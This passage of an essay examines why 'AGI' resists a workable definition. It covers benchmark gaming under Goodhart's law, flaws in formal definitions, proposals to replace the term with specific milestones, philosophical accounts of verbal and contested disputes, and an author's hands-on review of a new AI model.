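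Publishing a test also gives developers a reason to train for it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where the money supply might predict inflation less well once a central bank starts to control it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

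An example with invented numbers shows how this works for AI. Suppose a public test has 200 questions, and a model can answer 60 per cent of questions of that kind. Its developer then trains it on examples so similar to 100 of the questions that it gets all of those right. It gets 60 of the other 100 right, as before, so its score rises to 80 per cent, but it would still score 60 per cent on 200 new questions. The test stopped being an accurate guide to the model's ability once the developer had a reason to raise the score.

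A label as valuable as AGI would give developers a strong reason to game a test for it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that benchmarks help to shape engineering goals, which is normally a good thing. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their scores by training on data that is identical or nearly identical to the test. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write similar ones. Defining AGI by broad tasks also helps, because it gives developers no fixed list of questions to memorise.

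But the lack of a fixed list also lets two graders reach different totals. If Hendrycks and colleagues published exact questions and marking rules, everyone could calculate the same score, but every developer could train for it. Keeping the questions secret would make that harder, but outsiders would have to trust whoever held them. An independent auditor with unseen tasks, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, is a reasonable compromise, though the public would still have to trust the auditor.

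Definitions that count something simple can be even easier to exploit. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* proposes a concept for systems between narrow AI and AGI, defined by the absence of settings that a human must choose, such as how quickly a model adjusts during training. The book presents the ability to count these settings as an advantage. An engineer could reduce the count to zero by fixing every setting permanently, which would make the system less adaptable. The definition also requires competitive performance across diverse tasks. That would exclude the crudest tricks, but "competitive" and "diverse" are inexact terms, and counting was supposed to remove that inexactness.

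Training towards a target becomes a problem when there is an easier way to score points than building the ability being tested. If the only way to earn the ten points for long-term memory is to build a system that remembers whatever its users tell it, developers who try to earn them will produce something useful.

### Whether generality depends on the choice of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* argues formally that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, the weight of each task, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. It then defines AGI relative to those four choices, with nine requirements that include breadth, learning, transfer between tasks and robustness.

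Its central theorem is that a system can be AGI relative to one mix of tasks and not relative to another. The proof uses two tasks, one of which the system does better than the other, and a pass mark between the two scores. The system passes if the mix consists entirely of the task it does better, and fails if the mix consists entirely of the other task.

This proof works for the breadth requirement, but it establishes very little. The definition already refers to the mix of tasks, so it would be surprising if the mix never changed the verdict. A mix of one task is also a strange test of *generality*. People who disagree about Astra need to know whether two sensible mixes, each with thousands of tasks, would give different verdicts. The theorem doesn't show that they would, though they may well, just as counting jobs and counting wages give different verdicts under OpenAI's charter.

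Other claims in the paper go further than their proofs.

- **Small changes.** The paper says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop a system from being AGI. Its proof needs a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose a system may fail 5 per cent of tasks and currently fails 2 per cent. Moving 1 per cent of the weight onto a task it can't do raises its failure rate to about 3 per cent, and it still passes.
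- **Robustness.** The paper says a system cannot count as robust if some permitted disturbance makes it noticeably worse at any share of the tasks above zero. But if the definition tolerates trouble with 5 per cent of tasks, and a disturbance affects only 1 per cent, the system meets the requirement. The last step of the proof works only if the definition tolerates no trouble at all.
- **Certification.** The paper argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can always tell from another program's code whether it has a given kind of behaviour. That theorem covers programs that may run for ever. The systems in the paper have limited time and memory, so an examiner could often just run them until the limit, and the paper doesn't show that the theorem still applies.

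People could still test Astra even if the argument about certification were sound. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that a particular program will stop, although no program can decide for every program whether it will.

The paper correctly proves that a system's worst average score, across all possible mixes of a finite set of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. Requiring high performance on every mix therefore means requiring it on every task. The paper concludes from this that AGI cannot have a definition independent of the mix, but "scores at least 70 per cent on every task in the set" is such a definition. It is very demanding and still depends on the set of tasks, but it doesn't require weighting them. The paper accepts elsewhere that worst-case standards of this kind are well defined.

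It also calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors". That is true, at most, of forecasts that don't specify the tasks, and Khoja's forecast does specify them.

A claim that a system is general is incomplete without a set of tasks, just as a claim about speed is incomplete without a reference point. Drivers leave out "relative to the road" because everyone assumes it. People who talk about AGI have no shared assumption about tasks, so they need to say which ones they mean. Legg and Hutter's formula already specifies its tasks.

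The paper's own definition would be hard to use as a replacement for "AGI". Anyone applying it would have to choose the tasks, weights, scoring method and resources, and then set more than ten thresholds and tolerances. The definition could be extremely exact once all of these were in place, but it is far from simple, and two people who made different choices would again be talking about different things.

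### What people can learn from a flawed test

All strict definitions have flaws. The best defence of them is that when somebody states a test in advance, other people can find out what is wrong with it. Hendrycks and colleagues had published all ten of GPT-5's scores, so Fourati could show how much its total depends on the method of averaging. ARC Prize ran both harnesses and described them, so readers could learn that Astra's result depended on its memory. Nobody can check Jensen Huang's announcement in this way, because he named no test.

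A test with a known flaw can also remain useful. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, its owner can subtract two, but can't correct a friend's opinion that they "look about right" because its error is unknown. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that a system can score 90 overall with a zero in one domain can set a minimum for each domain, and one who knows that companies train on public questions can write new ones.

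But people learn from a flawed test this way only if they say beforehand what its result would mean, as the forum contributor did with ARC-AGI-2.

Revising a flawed test helps less when passing it has immediate consequences. Researchers who discover that a benchmark was too easy can build a harder one, but a company that gives up its rights when a model passes may not get them back when somebody finds the flaw. The people who write such a test therefore need to agree on a procedure for challenging a result before they know whom the result will favour.

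## Whether to replace the term with more specific ones

Every test of AGI has flaws, and announcements of AGI tend to start arguments about wording. Perhaps people should drop the term and say what they mean. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, recommended this in 2026. She thinks "AGI" was a useful term twenty years ago but that progress in AI has made it a bad one.

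### Why the term worked from a distance

Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", meaning that the term covers many related ideas. In the early 2000s, each AI system did one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. These systems were so far from all of those ideas that it hardly mattered which one a speaker meant. The best systems of 2026 meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others', so the term alone no longer makes a speaker's meaning clear enough.

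A contributor to an online forum compared using the term "AGI" to planning a holiday in New York. Friends far away can agree to buy plane tickets without discussing whether they mean the city or the state. Once they are in Times Square, "Let's go to New York" is no help, and they have to choose a theatre, a show and seats. The AI researcher Irving made the same point in June 2026, using the example of a drive to the Bay Area.

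Getting closer to AGI would have caused little trouble for the term if AI had improved evenly. Toner imagines AI progressing from preschooler to high-school student to PhD graduate, in which case it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI's capabilities are jagged, so it meets different definitions at different times.

Suppose one person defines AGI as matching humans at answering exam questions, another as matching them at running a month-long project, and a third as matching them at learning an unfamiliar job. On an invented scale where human performance is 100, AI starts at 40 on all three at the start of 2020.

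| Ability | Even progress: points a year | Reaches 100 in | Jagged progress: points a year | Reaches 100 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 12 | 2025 | 20 | 2023 |
| Month-long project | 11 | 2025 | 6 | 2030 |
| Unfamiliar job | 10 | 2026 | 4 | 2035 |

If progress is even, the three people disagree for a year, and a forecast of "AGI in five or six years" is right by each person's definition. If progress is jagged, they disagree for twelve years, even though every ability improves steadily and nobody changes their definition.

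The forum contributor took the amount of argument about AGI as a sign that it must be very close. The example suggests the weaker conclusion that AI has met the easiest definition, since that is when the argument starts. No one in the example could tell from the argument in 2024 that AI was still eleven years from meeting the hardest definition.

Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way earlier AI was not. People responded by calling such systems "general-purpose AI", which left them with two terms that sound alike but mean different things.

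### Naming the milestone

In Toner's experience, people mostly use "AGI" to make one of two predictions. One is that AI still has a long way to go. People who mean this can say so directly, or talk about "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. That term is vague too, but Toner thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for people to refer to it meaningfully.

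Others want to say that the world will change sharply once AI reaches some point. Toner advises them to name the point and explain why it would cause the change. The first two columns of this table are based on her examples, and the third lists some questions they leave open.

| Milestone | Why it might matter | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI could improve itself at increasing speed | Whether people who set goals or approve spending are doing research |
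| AI as adaptable as humans | People could lose their jobs permanently | Which humans, and how much training each side gets |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI could keep running without people | Whether depending on a few human repair workers would disqualify it |
| AI with moral status | People would have to treat it differently | Which test would show this |

None of these milestones is much more exact than AGI, and some might be harder for outsiders to check. There is no accepted test for moral status. The only conclusive test of self-sufficiency would be to remove the people, which is the outcome that makes the milestone frightening. A company can also be as vague about a specific milestone as about AGI. OpenAI plans to build a fully autonomous AI researcher, but its leaders said they would settle what that meant when the time came.

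Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), suggests a more precise meaning for "automated research". Research at a company counts as automated if progress would slow down more when the company stopped using AI than when it fired all its human researchers. Suppose a lab makes 10 discoveries a year, but would make 4 without its AI and 7 without its researchers. Its research counts as automated because it would lose 6 discoveries a year without the AI and only 3 without the researchers. Research can therefore pass Todd's test before it is fully automated. Outsiders would have to estimate both losses, since no company is likely to run the experiment.

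Numbers in a definition can also be less exact than they look. One of the milestones Todd reproduces from AI Futures, a forecasting group, is a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over a project's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. Suppose the median researcher has 1 good idea a month and the best has 5. If the lead is a difference, the best researcher is 4 ideas ahead, so the AI needs 5 + 8 = 13 ideas a month. If the lead is a ratio, the best researcher is 5 times as productive, and doubling that lead means multiplying by 5 twice, so the AI needs 5 × 25 = 125, nearly ten times as many.

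The milestones do better at removing ambiguity. Two people who disagree about whether AI has automated research at a particular company are at least talking about the same event and can look at the same evidence. Todd gives about a 25 per cent chance that AI able to automate AI research will arrive before 2029. A critic can ask what he counts as research, but won't mistake his forecast for one about AI becoming conscious or doing physical work such as plumbing.

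A specific milestone also comes with a reason to care about it, and people can dispute that reason. Someone might accept that AI will automate research but deny that progress will then speed up, perhaps because experiments would still take months to run. That disagreement is easy to miss when both sides are arguing about AGI.

Toner also likes more dramatic milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She prefers energy to economic statistics because she understands that some of the people who have thought hardest about the subject expect huge changes that might not show up in those statistics. Such rapid energy growth would be easy to check, but by the time it happened, most of the important decisions about AI would already have been made, and a milestone early enough to guide those decisions is harder to verify.

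### What is left when nobody may say "AGI"

Some disputes can be settled without a milestone, because they disappear once people stop using the disputed word. The philosopher David Chalmers borrows an example from William James in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk stays between them, and the question is whether he goes round the squirrel. He does in the sense that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of passing from its front to its side to its back. People who answer differently agree about where the man and the squirrel went, and disagree only about what "go round" means.

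Chalmers offers a method for finding out whether a dispute is like this.

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for something the two sides still disagree about, and whose answer would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If they find something, they can argue about that. If they find nothing, the dispute was almost certainly about the word.

If their new sentence contains another suspicious word, they can ban that one too. Chalmers allows an exception for very basic concepts. For example, people who can't use the word "good" might have no other way to express a real moral disagreement. AGI is unlikely to be such a concept, since people can describe what a system does in many other ways.

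Eliezer Yudkowsky gave similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. He adds that a shared word can hide disagreement as well as create it. He imagines a group of futurists who congratulate each other for all expecting "Artificial Intelligence" within thirty years. If they had to describe what they expected to see, they might find that their predictions were very different. Two forecasters who both expect AGI by 2030 could also be predicting different things.

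If an enthusiast says that GPT-6 Astra is AGI and a sceptic says it isn't, this method requires both to stop saying "AGI", "human-level" and "truly intelligent". They can agree on Astra's published scores, and that it is better at some things than at others. They would probably still disagree about questions like these.

- After three months in an accounts department, would Astra make fewer mistakes than on its first day, without anyone rewriting its instructions?
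- If it did the same routine job 1,000 times, how often would it fail, and would it notice?
- What share of the work in a given occupation would employers hand over to it without having a person check the results?
- How well does it cope with problems unlike those in its training?
- How long can it pursue a goal before someone has to step in?

People could look for answers to all of these questions with experiments or surveys. Some of the disagreement might also disappear at the next round. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It finishes a 100-step job without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An enthusiast looking at single steps and a sceptic looking at finished jobs would disagree about whether the agent is reliable, even though neither would be wrong about how it performs.

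Chalmers calls his second technique for disputes about what something *is* the subscript gambit. The enthusiast might define AGI₁ as AI that can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. The sceptic might define AGI₂ as AI that can do this and also never fails at something an eight-year-old finds easy. They may well agree that Astra is not AGI₂, and can then discuss whether it is AGI₁ and whether those failures matter for anything they plan to use it for.

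Banning the word "AGI" doesn't work everywhere. Chalmers points out that disputes about words can matter a great deal in laws, contracts and promises. In a Monty Python sketch, a man who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. He can't ignore the meaning of "argument", because it determines whether he got what he paid for. Similarly, Microsoft and OpenAI couldn't ignore the meaning of "AGI" while their contract contained the term.

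Words with strong associations are another exception. Whether a community calls an act "torture" affects how people feel about it, even if they already know what happened. People associate "AGI" with scientific triumph and enormous profits. A company that agreed to describe its model without the term might lose some publicity, and a critic might lose an easy target.

### Whether one definition could win

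If "AGI" is an essentially contested concept, the field may never settle on one meaning. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) illustrates the idea with an imaginary championship in a game similar to skittles, with no points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, and others in height or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and give good reasons, but no general principle can decide between them.

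Gallie thinks that art, democracy and social justice are "essentially contested concepts", whose proper use people will always dispute. He lists seven conditions for such a concept, and AGI fits some of them better than others.

| Gallie's condition | How well AGI fits |
|---|---|
| The term credits a valued achievement | Well: companies announce AGI with pride, though some people dread it |
| The achievement has several parts | Well |
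| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Well: breadth, speed of learning and paid work all have supporters |
| The achievement can change in ways nobody can predict | Well: language models changed what people expect general ability to look like |
| Each side knows that others use the term differently, and defends its own use | Partly: researchers often do, but many speakers never say which meaning they intend |
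| All sides trace their use to an example whose authority they accept | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses helps to develop the achievement | Plausible in research, less so in marketing |

On the first condition, *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, finds that definitions of AGI contain a range of incompatible values. If this is right, choosing between the definitions partly means choosing what to value, and further test results will not settle that choice.

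The sixth condition, a shared example, is the hardest to judge, and Aguilera Briones leaves it open. The human mind is the obvious candidate. Gallie doesn't require the example to be precise, since he accepts a vague tradition of revolts against inequality as the example for democracy. But Goertzel regards the human level as arbitrary, and Legg and Hutter's formula makes no reference to people.

Gallie relies on the last two conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one. He concedes that the first five could also describe people who mistakenly think they are playing the same game. Those people could end their dispute by giving each game its own name, but this wouldn't work for Gallie's rival teams, because each wants to be champion at the same game.

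If a company uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do office work and a critic uses it to mean one that learns as a child does, they seem to be talking about different things, and separate names would help them. Researchers who argue over which test best captures general ability are closer to Gallie's teams, which disagree about the best way to play the same game. More specific terms could therefore end many of the arguments about AGI, but probably not all of them. A single official definition would have trouble settling either kind of dispute.

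Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, goes further and compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things (quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, 2025). She thinks the concept refers to nothing real and that richer scientific ideas can explain anything it explained.

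This is a serious objection to explaining a model's success by its "general intelligence", but a weaker one to using "AGI" as the name of a threshold. "Recession" is not a fundamental concept in any science, but economists can agree on a rule for when one has begun, and forecasters can then predict one.

### Levels, adaptability and working definitions

Some people want to improve the term instead of abandoning it. Google DeepMind's levels rate how good a system is across a wide range of non-physical tasks, rather than whether it is AGI. "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI beats everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, which Todd thinks is sensible because employers who need a specialist do not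 hire someone at random.

Levels let people agree on part of the answer. An enthusiast and a sceptic who disagree about whether a model is AGI might both place it between Emerging and Competent. Levels create several boundaries to argue about instead of one, but less depends on each.

When a system's capabilities are jagged, its level also depends on what share of tasks must meet the standard. Suppose a system is Superhuman at four of ten kinds of task, Expert at three, and only Emerging at the other three. It is Expert AGI if a level must be reached on 60 per cent of tasks, but only Emerging AGI if the requirement is 80 per cent. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing a score for each ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their ten domains, but then people who want a single answer have to combine the scores themselves.

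*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* proposes a new goal instead. The February 2026 paper, by AI pioneer Yann LeCun and three co-authors, argues that humans are not general, because evolution specialised them for survival. Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary chess programs beat him easily.

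Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people never have enough of these and can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without those limits, so this dispute, too, may be largely about what "general" means.

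The proposed replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. It is measured by how quickly a system learns. Measuring learning speed has an advantage over using a fixed list of tasks, because developers can't train a system for a task nobody has thought of yet. It also addresses learning on the job, which would probably divide people over Astra even if they never used the term "AGI".

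The paper says that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, but SAI is hard to assess. It sets no time limit, so it is unclear whether a system that needs ten years to master plumbing would qualify. It also doesn't define "useful", as the paper acknowledges. Speed of learning is hard to measure fairly, because a system that already knows a task from its training would look like the fastest learner even though it has not adapted to anything. An evaluator would need tasks that are new to every system being compared.

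Yudkowsky warned against inventing a new word to replace a banned one. The term SAI shows why, since readers of the paper could easily end up arguing about what counts as SAI.

A more modest approach is to keep "AGI" and say each time what it means, as Todd does. He takes the most common meaning to be an AI more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and concluded in early 2026 that no system had reached that threshold. One reason he gives for this threshold is that AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas AI that can do nearly everything they can would be more like a large addition to the workforce.

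Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, did the same in November 2026 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He was reviewing Claude Fable 5.2, a new Anthropic model he had used before its launch. For that article, he defined AGI as an AI that does as well as most experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He noted that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, since computer tasks are only part of them. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI.

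Readers can see how Mollick reached his conclusion. He asked Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business, and wrote that if AGI means an AI that can consistently do so by itself, "we are likely not there yet".

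His other tests also produced mixed results. Fable wrote a research paper on whether lower registration fees lead to more new companies. He thought it was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students, but it was 182 pages long because Fable kept adding analyses and never cut any. Fable also hadn't registered its plan in advance, although he had asked it to. When it built a website about a famous poetry course, the first version was accurate but dull, and Fable didn't notice until he complained.

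Because Mollick stated his definition, a reader who cares about whole jobs can ignore the "almost" and use his observations. The definition is still inexact, since it uses "most" twice, and he chose the tasks himself. He also published it after he had used the model, so he could have chosen a definition that suited the result. Applying the same definition to later models would reduce that risk.

### Whether the public needs a loose word

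One might object that precision suits researchers but is useless in politics, because ministers have no time for a list of milestones and voters will not read definitions. From "AGI", they can at least understand that something very large may be coming. Toner partly agrees. She thinks vagueness is a strength in the slang term "AGI-pilled", which describes someone who expects AI to become extremely good very soon and to matter enormously. Todd likewise admits that the AI Futures milestones are much less catchy than "AGI", and that "transformative AI" never caught on.

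But Todd also reports that only about 10 per cent of the public know what "AGI" stands for, compared with about 70 per cent of people at the biggest AI conference, so the term is a poor way to tell the public what is at stake. Switching to careful wording like "virtually all cognitive tasks" won't help much, because, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says, quoted by Toner, such phrases make people's eyes glaze over, and people interpret them in very different ways.

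A concrete description can be clearer and more striking than the term "AGI". Readers can understand "Within three years, an AI company may be able to replace its entire software staff with AI" without a definition of intelligence, and a minister can ask what would follow from it. If it doesn't happen, everyone can see that the prediction was wrong.

Loose use of "AGI" can also weaken warnings. Todd worries that if people hear that AGI is already here and see that life has barely changed, they will conclude that it was never a big deal. They may then ignore warnings about much more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, so they might welcome a calmer public, but they would presumably want people to be calm because of the evidence, not because a company used the term early.

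A broad term is still useful. A government can fund "cancer research" even though cancer is many different diseases, but a doctor needs to know which kind a patient has and how far it has spread before choosing a treatment. Similarly, a parliament can debate AGI, provided that someone asks which systems and abilities a bill covers before the vote.
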